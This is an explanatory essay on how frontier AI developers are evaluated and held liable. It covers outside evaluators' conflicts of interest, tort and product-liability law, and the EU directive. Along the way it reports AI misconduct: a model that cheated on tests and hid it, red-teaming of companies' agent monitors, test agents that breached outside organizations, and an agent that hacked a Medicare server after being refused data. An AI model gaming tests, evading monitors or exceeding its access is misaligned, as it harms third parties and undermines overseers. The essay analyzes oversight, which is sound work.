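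Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, which might have been able to do some of those tasks honestly, while counting it as success gives the model credit for work it did not do. But finding a flaw in the test software is also a skill that would help in a cyberattack. A law requiring extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above 40 hours would exempt GPT-5.6 Sol if cheating counted as failure, but would cover it under either of the other scoring rules. Such a law would therefore have to specify the scoring rule.

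METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI likewise placed the model below its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, although it treated the model as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. Their agreement about self-improvement is weaker evidence than two separate measurements would be, because METR relied partly on OpenAI's data.

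METR also found some reassurance in how openly the model misbehaved. OpenAI's monitoring had caught it cheating and concealing it, and the company had told METR about these incidents. METR wrote that it could worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR said that testing before release cannot show whether such a model is safer or just better at hiding its misbehavior, and that evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems.

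Some of METR's later work uses such access. In October, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research finished three weeks of trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. According to METR, they discovered several new vulnerabilities. A single METR employee had done the same with part of Anthropic's monitoring in the spring, with a similar result. In each exercise, only one or two people found weaknesses that the company could then fix, but they could not establish how many remained.

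### When the test does the damage

The Hugging Face break-in was one of several times in 2026 that a test harmed outsiders. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reported that one model had published a malicious software package that then ran on 15 systems. *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (The Blaze, 2026) reported that by September the count had risen to four incidents and METR had begun an eight-week investigation. The Blaze is hostile to both Anthropic and METR, but it also reported that Anthropic had left METR free to take longer.

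More than one leading developer has therefore failed to contain its own hacking tests. In October, some 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents. They also urged everyone who tests models for hacking ability to adopt such standards immediately, according to The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists*. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, did not sign and regards the incidents as engineering failures, not evidence of an existential risk. Even if he is right, containment standards are meant to prevent such failures.

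Containment can make a test less informative, though. If a model has no internet connection, testers cannot see what it would do with one. They can build an imitation internet, but a convincing one is expensive, and a crude one makes it easier for the model to recognize the test.

Attackers have already targeted outside testers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to the account it uses for public models, and had later systematically probed its publicly accessible computers. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

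### Who pays the auditor?

Even a good test is of little use if the tester has a reason to misreport the result. When a company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor risks losing the client by reporting a violation, and suffers for ignoring one only if someone else discovers it. Honest auditors may then lose business to lenient ones.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested how much damage this conflict can do and whether regulators can repair it. Gujarat requires many industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment, which the researchers ran with the state's regulator for two years at 473 plants. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system and let the others go on hiring and paying their own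 auditors.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians then repeated the measurements at a random sample of the plants, a procedure called back-checking. In the second year, auditors with more accurate readings earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the soot and dust in their smoke. The back-checks found that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful under the new one, which suggests that the incentives were more to blame than the people.

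The plants' average emissions also fell by about 0.2 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences among plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which the regulator was most likely to punish, so the better audits probably worked because the regulator used its legal power to act on them.

Because this was a randomized trial, it is much stronger evidence than a comparison of honest and dishonest auditors would be. But Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so we can't tell from the main result how much each change contributed. AI evaluators also differ from Gujarat's auditors in that they publish under their own names for an audience that includes many experts, and they could lose donors and staff if they became known for leniency. This might protect them from the worst of the conflict of interest, but nobody has tested whether it does.

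### Boeing's examiners

The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX involved the same conflict, at a safety agency that many people regarded as a model. American law lets the FAA delegate much of the work of certifying an aircraft to the manufacturer's employees, who examine the design on the FAA's behalf while the manufacturer pays and supervises them.

The MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. It did so on two flights that crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. According to the final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), a Boeing test pilot in a simulator once took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and called the outcome "catastrophic". Some of the employees who acted for the FAA knew this, but the committee found no evidence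 that they had told the agency.

The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey. Of the employees with delegated powers who responded, 39 percent perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. In 2019, a panel of American and foreign aviation authorities concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The agency could legally refuse certification but lacked the information that would have given it a reason to.

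Congress responded in 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it and by penalizing supervisors who interfere with them. It kept delegation because the FAA could not easily replace the manufacturers' expertise. AI regulators would face a similar shortage of expertise. The FAA had certified many safe aircraft through delegation, so the 737 MAX does not prove that delegated examination always fails. It does suggest that delegated examiners need a protected way to report directly to the government, and that the government needs enough experts of its own to understand what they report.

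### METR's money

Unlike the Gujarat auditors, METR is not paid by the companies it evaluates. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier developers. Its policy used to be looser. Beth Barnes, its founder and chief executive, had written that METR was open to donations from individual employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as these donations made up less than half of its funding.

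Critics say the money comes indirectly. The American Conservative reports that METR receives funds from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario Amodei's sister. METR's published list of supporters includes neither Open Philanthropy nor Coefficient Giving, but it ends with "many others", so it does not disprove the claim.

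A related accusation concerns Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who supports Coefficient Giving. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes a claim by the writer Kevin Bass, which Protos did not verify, that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help pay for METR. Forbes estimated that Moskovitz and his wife had donated up to 0.8 percent of Anthropic to a nonprofit, a stake that would be worth more than $7 billion at the company's May valuation. Moskovitz replied that the shares "are entirely in our foundation" and bring him no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, said his organization had not received the shares.

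Even if the claim is true, this conflict would be weaker than the one in Gujarat, because Anthropic could not take the money back after an unfavorable report. The donor's foundation would still lose money if such a report lowered the value of its Anthropic shares. METR said in August that it had secured about $71 million in commitments in six months. It could largely settle the dispute by publishing how much each donor gives.

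METR's other ties to the companies are better documented, mostly by METR itself. The companies give it large amounts of free model use. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR, la organización que Anthropic propone* (2026) notes that its staff includes former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares premises with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

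### Access as a form of payment

AI companies can withhold access even from evaluators they don't fund. After investigating the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. They said that, apart from information OpenAI had redacted, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions, and they stood by their findings. But they also said that worry about deterring developers from inviting outside evaluators after serious incidents had influenced their drafting and editing. The same pressure would affect any evaluator that depends on an invitation, whoever its donors are.

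OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report on its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Both sides understood that the teams were checking for confidential information, and METR said the review had not changed its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

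Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators more freedom in September, but agreeing on terms proved harder. The Indian Express, citing people familiar with the talks, reported that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish. The companies feared losing trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but did not seek to approve the full text of reports.

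By 15 October, Anthropic had given METR better terms. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have office space, company computers and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can redact narrowly defined kinds of information, but METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was removed. METR pays for its own part of the work.

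So far, these terms apply only to METR. New evaluators have narrower access and need Anthropic's approval to publish. They include SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report. Even METR's team cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture. The blogger thezvi welcomed the program but concluded that the companies had not delivered the full employee-like access they had promised.

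Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs calls the arrangement a pilot and expects the six to spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents. The monitoring exercises showed that one or two people can find important faults in a system they study closely, but not that six can watch a whole company.

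### Accenture's contract

Anthropic's other embedded evaluator is Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years, but Anthropic's announcement, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), does not support that claim. In it, Anthropic says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations, and that they also intend to work with other evaluators and developers.

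The conflict of interest is real, though. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic justified this by the urgency of the work and said that in the long term, funding "should come from pooled or government sources". Accenture also has a commercial interest in Anthropic's success. Nine months earlier, Anthropic (2025) had announced that the two companies were forming a joint business group to sell Claude models to other businesses, and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on them.

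More than 100 AI researchers, including Hinton, published minimum conditions for embedded evaluators on the day of the Accenture announcement. One condition, which Accenture appears to fail, is that an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with a frontier developer. The researchers also ruled out payment that depends on the findings, and nothing in the announcement suggests that Accenture's payment does. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it.

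Accenture has revenue of roughly $70 billion a year, so even $200 million a year from Anthropic would be less than 0.3 percent of the total. The company could afford to lose this client, but the managers of the joint business group might be less willing to, and they could put pressure on their colleagues at Faculty. Marc Warner, who runs Faculty, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports, so "independence and transparency are critical". A published rule separating the two groups would be better evidence of Faculty's independence than his assurance.

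### What better rules can fix

Payment is the easiest problem to fix. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair compensation, and the Gujarat trial suggests that paid evaluators can report honestly if the company they examine does not control the money. Anthropic's planned billion comes to $200 million a year. If developers paid such sums into a fund run by a regulator, the regulator could hire the same evaluators without letting any developer choose or dismiss them. It could assign them at random from a list of qualified teams and have a second team repeat part of each evaluation.

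Legal rights of access and publication would reduce the pressure on evaluators to stay on good terms with developers. A developer could still remove trade secrets from the public version of a report, but the regulator would receive the full version. This would also help with the dispute over what counts as a secret, because someone other than the developer could decide whether a redaction was justified.

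Common scoring rules would make capability tests harder to manipulate. Evaluators could publish a separate result for each way of counting cheating, as METR did, and a legislature could choose which result to use for each danger. Inspections of the test environment would also help, and a shared register of incidents would let laboratories learn from one another's mistakes.

Even with all of this, a failed search for a dangerous ability would not prove that the ability is absent. Back-checks would also work less well than they did in Gujarat, where a second technician could measure the same smokestack and show that the auditor was wrong. A second AI evaluator can repeat a hacking test, but has no comparable way to measure whether a model would deceive its developer in a situation that has not yet arisen. Two honest evaluators might read the same records and disagree, and a regulator could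 not reward the more accurate one without knowing the answer.

Evaluators are also scarce. Barnes has said that METR's recruitment depends partly on its fundraising because AI companies offer such high pay. People who understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them have often worked for a developer, or know people who do. A regulator could bar anyone from evaluating a recent employer or a close friend's team, but excluding everyone with a connection to the industry would rule out many of the people able to do the work.

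## Does the threat of being sued make developers careful?

A company that has to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent that harm, even if no official examines its models. Whether it takes the right precautions depends on what a court would make it pay for and how likely its victims are to win.

Most American lawsuits over accidents rest on negligence, which makes a company liable only if it failed to take reasonable care. Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known definition of reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose while its attendant was away. He wrote that an owner should take a precaution if its burden, B, is less than the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the resulting loss, L.

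Economists apply this formula to one precaution at a time, comparing its cost with the expected harm it prevents. Suppose $100 million of extra containment would cut the chance of a $10 billion accident from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. Expected harm would fall from $200 million to $50 million. The developer would be negligent to omit the containment, because it costs $100 million and prevents $150 million in expected harm.

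If the same containment cut the chance only to 1.2 percent, it would save $80 million, and the developer could lawfully skip it. Nobody can estimate the risk from a frontier model precisely enough to tell 0.5 percent from 1.2 percent, so the outcome of a case could depend on which expert the jury believed. Jurors would also know that the accident had happened, which tends to make it look more predictable than it was.

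### The risk that remains after reasonable care

Even with the extra containment, $50 million of expected harm remains. The victims bear it under negligence, because the developer did all the law required, whereas strict liability makes the developer pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful.

This can change whether the developer goes ahead with the project at all, but not whether it pays for containment, which saves more than it costs under either rule. Suppose the project would earn the developer $30 million after it had paid for the containment. The expected harm is $50 million, so society would lose $20 million on average. If the developer faced only negligence liability, it would still go ahead and keep the $30 million. Under strict liability, it would expect to lose $20 million and would drop the project, or wait until it could be done more safely.

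The economist Steven Shavell set out this difference between negligence and strict liability in 1980. Courts in negligence cases usually examine how carefully someone did a thing, and seldom whether they should have done it less often. Strict liability makes developers pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful, so it can slow each company's AI development without any agreement between companies. It would stop projects whose risks were large compared with their profits.

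Liability could also stop some worthwhile projects. If the project in the example would also give $40 million of benefits to people who never pay the developer, such as patients helped by published research, society would gain $20 million overall. The developer would still drop the project, because it would have to pay for the harm to outsiders but would earn nothing from the benefits to them.

American courts already apply strict liability to a few "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting, and a version of it to defective products. But to prove that a product's design was defective, a claimant often has to show that a safer and practical design existed, so courts still have to do much of Hand's calculation.

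### What a claimant has to prove

A claimant in a negligence case must prove that the developer owed a duty of care, that it breached the duty, and that the breach caused damage of a kind the law compensates. In a product liability case, the claimant must prove a defect instead of a breach.

Duty is usually easy to establish if someone is physically hurt, because companies must take care not to injure people they foreseeably endanger, including strangers. It is much harder to establish if the victim has only lost money. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015, local businesses sued the gas company over lost customers. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that they could not recover purely economic losses under negligence law. If an AI agent shut down part of a power grid, shops that closed for a week might get nothing, although their losses could make up most of the total.

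Psychological harm can raise a similar problem. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes a December 2025 decision in which a federal court dismissed claims that an online gambling company had designed its product to be addictive. The court held that New York's product liability law requires a physical injury.

To prove a breach, a claimant needs to know what the developer did and what else it could have done, but the developer holds most of the evidence. Hugging Face, the victim of one attack by AI agents, could see what the agents did on its servers but not the message board where they had planned it. *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (Iowa Attorney General's Office) announced that 15 states had asked OpenAI to preserve its documents about the attack. A private claimant can also demand such documents,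 but generally has to file a plausible complaint first, without having seen them.

Plaintiffs can sometimes find the evidence they need in public documents. The parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT designed a 25-day plan for her to stop taking her medication and that she died as a result. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that the parents rely on OpenAI's published rules for its models. Those rules absolutely forbade reproducing copyrighted text but gave less weight to guidance on medical advice. The parents argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to build the safeguard their daughter needed. OpenAI had not yet answered in court, and said it had since withdrawn the model she used.

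An agent's autonomy also makes breach harder to prove. The law does not treat an agent as a person who can be negligent, or as an employee for whose wrongs the company is automatically liable. The claimant therefore has to show that a person made a careless decision, such as leaving a test environment connected to the internet. If the developer took every reasonable precaution and the agent still escaped the test environment, a negligence claim would fail.

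Negligence covers unintended harm, so it is no defense for developers to say, as they sometimes do, that they did not intend what their agents did. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham University, complained in *Of course the government should regulate AI* (Los Angeles Times) that many people treat OpenAI's lack of intent as settling the matter.

Causation is hardest to prove when a criminal uses a model. *More Suits Filed Blaming ChatGPT In Canada School Shooting* (Field, 2026) reports that 30 more lawsuits over the shooting reached federal court in California in September. Survivors claim that ChatGPT helped the attacker plan it. The province of British Columbia has also sued OpenAI for failing to report the attacker's violent activity, according to *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*, on the Lithuanian site tv3.lt. A deliberate crime can break the chain of causation between a company's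 carelessness and the harm. Courts make an exception if the crime was the very danger that the company should have guarded against, so these claimants will have to prove that it was.

People who sue also have to show that the harm would probably not have happened without the model. Suppose a model raises the success rate of a kind of attack from 10 percent to 15 percent. The model then accounts for one in three successful attacks. But any given one would probably have succeeded anyway, so each victim loses in court and the developer pays nothing. If the model raised the rate to 25 percent, it would account for three in five, and the developer might have to pay for all the successful attacks.

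Open weights make these problems worse. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can remove its safeguards, combine it with other models and run it without keeping records. The victim of an attack may never find out which model the attacker used. If they do, the developer can argue that the person who removed the safeguards caused the harm. The victim could reply that the removal was foreseeable, but the developer would still have a much stronger defense than if the attacker had used a model running on the developer's servers.

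### What have courts decided about chatbots?

*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the most influential ruling so far, concerned a chatbot rather than a frontier developer's agents. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell, died by suicide. He had spent months talking to characters on the Character.AI app. On 21 May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead.

The judge held that the app was a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about ideas or expressions in the conversations. She also held that the company owed a duty of care, because by releasing the app it had created a foreseeable risk that it could control. The company argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the claims, but the judge said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.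 She dismissed the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

She also allowed claims against Google, which had allegedly supplied the underlying technology and computing services. A company that makes a defective component can be liable for the finished product. This part of the ruling could matter to frontier developers, because many companies build products on their models.

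None of this established that anyone was at fault. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true, and the parties settled before a court tested them, according to Mondaq. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a page by the free-speech group FIRE, calls the judge's First Amendment analysis cursory and points out that defendants have no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) treats the decision as part of a wider trend in which courts look at how software is designed instead of exempting it as a service. Eric Goldman's blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* warns that such early victories may give claimants false hope.

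*Raine v. OpenAI* has not gone as far. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued in San Francisco in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT gave him detailed instructions and that OpenAI failed to warn parents of known dangers. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company denied ChatGPT had caused his death, blamed his misuse of the chatbot, and said he had broken its terms, which prohibit asking for advice on self-harm.

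In early 2026, California coordinated *Raine* with 11 other ChatGPT product liability cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reproduces the order and a motion describing eight of the cases, five of which concern deaths. OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a "software based service". If the judge agrees that it is a service, the product liability claims would fail, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), although ordinary negligence claims do not depend on this question. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) reported on 1 December that the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

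A related federal ruling was purely procedural. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss his estate's lawsuit because his mother's estate was already suing in state court. On 13 April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg let both cases continue, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

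States have also sued OpenAI. Florida's June 2026 complaint brings claims of negligence, strict liability and public nuisance and seeks up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). The Florida Attorney General's Office also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable. Eight more states sued on 14 October, mainly over allegedly false claims that ChatGPT was safe. Iowa brought a separate claim about the company's testing of autonomous agents (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

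Khan cites judges' early rulings as evidence that existing law can discipline AI companies. The rulings show that a well-written complaint can survive an attempt to dismiss it. But they mostly concern people who used a chatbot themselves and whose families could often read the conversations. A stranger harmed by an AI agent would usually have less evidence.

### Who could sue over the Medicare intrusion?

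In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent lacked some of the safeguards that OpenAI's public models have. An Australian government site that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance, refused it some information, and the agent then found a way to run its own commands on the server. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server.

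OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The company told Information Age that the agent had obtained data including aggregate health statistics and internal file names (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor".

Patients therefore have no obvious claim. The government could try to recover the cost of investigating the intrusion and securing the server, and argue that the agent trespassed on its computer. But the sum would probably be trivial for OpenAI. Damages reflect what happened, not what a more capable agent with the same faults might have done to a hospital system.

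The government's own systems missed the intrusion, so it could not have sued if OpenAI had kept quiet. OpenAI found the intrusion in August, during a review of billions of test and training runs, and reported it on 10 September by emailing a mailbox for tips from the public. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that 84 days passed between the intrusion and the notice. A developer that expects to be sued over what it finds may choose to search less thoroughly.

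Difficulty tracing harm to the developer can undermine even a perfect negligence rule. In the earlier example, containment cost $100 million and prevented $150 million of expected harm. If victims could trace only half of that harm to the developer, containment would save the developer only $75 million in expected damages, so skipping it would be negligent but still profitable.

Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend". A lack of intent could matter far more in a criminal case than in a negligence case, since many hacking offenses require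 intent.

Hugging Face has a better claim than Australia, because hundreds of agents attacked it for days and it had to investigate and repair its servers. It could sue for negligence, but OpenAI might argue that the losses were purely economic. It could also claim trespass, but in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) the California Supreme Court held that the owner must show damage to the computer or interference with how it works, not just unwanted use. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims of hacking recover their investigation costs if these reach $5,000 in a year, but the hacker must have acted knowingly or intentionally. It is unclear how a court would apply that requirement to a company whose agents broke in without being told to.

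Product liability is a poor fit for the break-in because it normally covers products that a company has sold or distributed, and one of the models was an unreleased research system. Neither problem would prevent a claim that running such agents is an abnormally dangerous activity, but a court would first have to agree that it is.

California avoids some of these difficulties because it can seek penalties and court orders without proving that it lost money. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state wants $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. The penalties would total $400,000 if a court counted 80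 violations, or $100 million if it instead counted 20,000 separate actions by the agents.

The court orders that states want could cost OpenAI more than the penalties. Arkansas has asked a court to stop the company from testing advanced models until it has adequate safeguards, according to Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children*. The consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits have sued four developers to suspend further AI development, according to *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*, in which the Russian trade site Sostav relays reporting by MediaPost. A court that granted either request would impose a slowdown, though it would need strong evidence to do so.

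### Changing who has to pay

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has made the most detailed case for strict liability. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that courts or legislatures should treat training and deploying advanced AI as abnormally dangerous. He objects to relying on negligence because nobody yet knows how to make the most capable systems reliably safe. A developer could use every known safeguard and still build something very dangerous, and a court would find no missing precaution. Weil would also extend punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, to cover some risks that ordinary damages leave out.

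Courts have been reluctant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities. They generally require that an activity remain highly dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care, and that it not be in common use. Weil's side has the better argument on common use, because only a handful of companies train frontier models, though developers would point out that hundreds of millions of people use AI. But a judge would still need convincing that training these models is as dangerous as Weil believes, and experts disagree about that.

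A Rhode Island bill introduced in 2025, which Weil supported, instead proposed making developers liable to non-users when a model did something that would be a tort, or civil wrong, if a human did it. A person who ran code on Hugging Face's servers with someone else's credentials could well have committed a tort. If so, under such a law Hugging Face would not have to prove that any OpenAI employee was careless.

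Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products, which would rule out OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service. It would also create a federal right to sue developers for defective design, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous products. The federal government, the states and private claimants could sue, and developers could not use their terms of service to waive users' rights. The act would help less with harm involving criminals or untraceable models, because claimants would still have to prove causation. The bill will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it before then.

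### The European Union's new directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product. It covers AI systems placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, including those that run on a company's own servers. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. A manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a defect even if it was not careless, but can generally avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect when it supplied the product.

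The revised directive also makes claims easier to prove. Once a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant documents. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If the technology is so complex that a defect or its link to the harm is excessively difficult to prove, the claimant need only show that the defect or link is likely for the court to presume it. The company can then try to rebut the presumption.

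The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognized psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the property was used only for work, and the loss or corruption of data, unless the data was used for work at all. Only individuals can claim, so a family like the Raines could use the directive but Hugging Face could not. A manufacturer has a defense if it never put the product on the market, which would protect developers against claims over purely internal models. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

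A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with some of these gaps. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for fault-based claims under national law, which companies can bring as well as individuals. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused its system's behavior. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European company attacked by an escaped agent therefore has to rely on national rules, which differ by country.

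### Does liability reduce accidents?

Economists have studied this question in other industries by comparing accidents before and after a change in the law. Several American states limited lawsuits over car accidents by having each driver's own insurer pay, a system called no-fault. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) compared the states from 1970 to 1998 and estimated that reducing liability this way raised traffic deaths by about 6 percent. A 2001 study by David Loughran at RAND, a research institute, found no significant effect. Drivers already have a strong reason to avoid crashes, since they might be killed, so one would expect liability to add only a little.

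The evidence from workplaces is more favorable. Workers' compensation makes employers pay for injuries regardless of fault, and many employers' premiums rise as their accident record worsens. Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated in 1989 that without workers' compensation, deaths at work would have been over 20 percent more frequent. Like AI developers, employers control many of the precautions while someone else suffers the injuries. But workplace claims are frequent and easy to trace, unlike claims over a catastrophe caused by a frontier model.

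Liability can also make companies spend money without improving safety. Active-duty members of the American armed forces generally cannot sue over their treatment in military hospitals, but their families can. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber (2019) used this difference to find that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital care by about 5 percent, with no measurable harm to patients. This suggests that some of the care doctors provided to avoid lawsuits was useless. An AI developer might similarly spend money on warnings and records that would help it in court but would not help contain an AI agent.

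In some cases, accidents have even become less common after liability was reduced. Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd (2007) estimated that laws limiting lawsuits in American states led to about 24,000 fewer accidental deaths between 1981 and 2000. They suggested that the laws did this by making medicines, safety equipment and doctors' services cheaper. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2012) studied small aircraft, whose manufacturers became exempt from most lawsuits once a plane was 18 years old. Accidents became less likely after that age, apparently because owners and pilots took more care when they could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer.

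That finding is a warning about products whose users control much of the danger, such as a chatbot that a business connects to its own files. It has little bearing on victims like Hugging Face, which could partly protect its servers but had no control over OpenAI's test. The estimate of 24,000 lives is less certain than the aircraft result, because states that limited lawsuits may have differed in other ways that affected accidents.

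These studies only measured kinds of harm that had already occurred, so they are better evidence that companies respond to frequent lawsuits than that they will prepare for a kind of disaster that has never come before a court.

There is little evidence from AI so far. Thubron credits the Raine lawsuit with several changes to ChatGPT, including a ban on discussing suicide with users under 18, although OpenAI relaxed some mental health restrictions a month later. The company acted long before any verdict, so a lawsuit can influence a developer through publicity as well as damages. However, negligence law already applied to OpenAI when it ran its hacking test in July, and the company still did not isolate the agents properly.

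## What if the damage is more than any company can pay?

A company cannot lose more than it owns. If a court orders it to pay $100 billion and it has $10 billion, it goes bankrupt and its victims share what it has. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that lawsuits deter such a company too little, because it treats any liability above its assets as equal to its assets. One of his examples is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

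Frontier developers are far richer than that utility but could also do more harm. Anthropic's public share sale in November 2026 valued it at around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Suppose a company of that value has a 0.1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can lose at most $1.5 trillion, so its own expected loss is only $1.5 billion. Its expected loss would be the same if the accident did $50 trillion of harm.

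Victims would recover even less than the shareholders lost. Most of the company's value is expected future profit, which a catastrophe would probably wipe out. Victims could claim only its cash, chips and other property.

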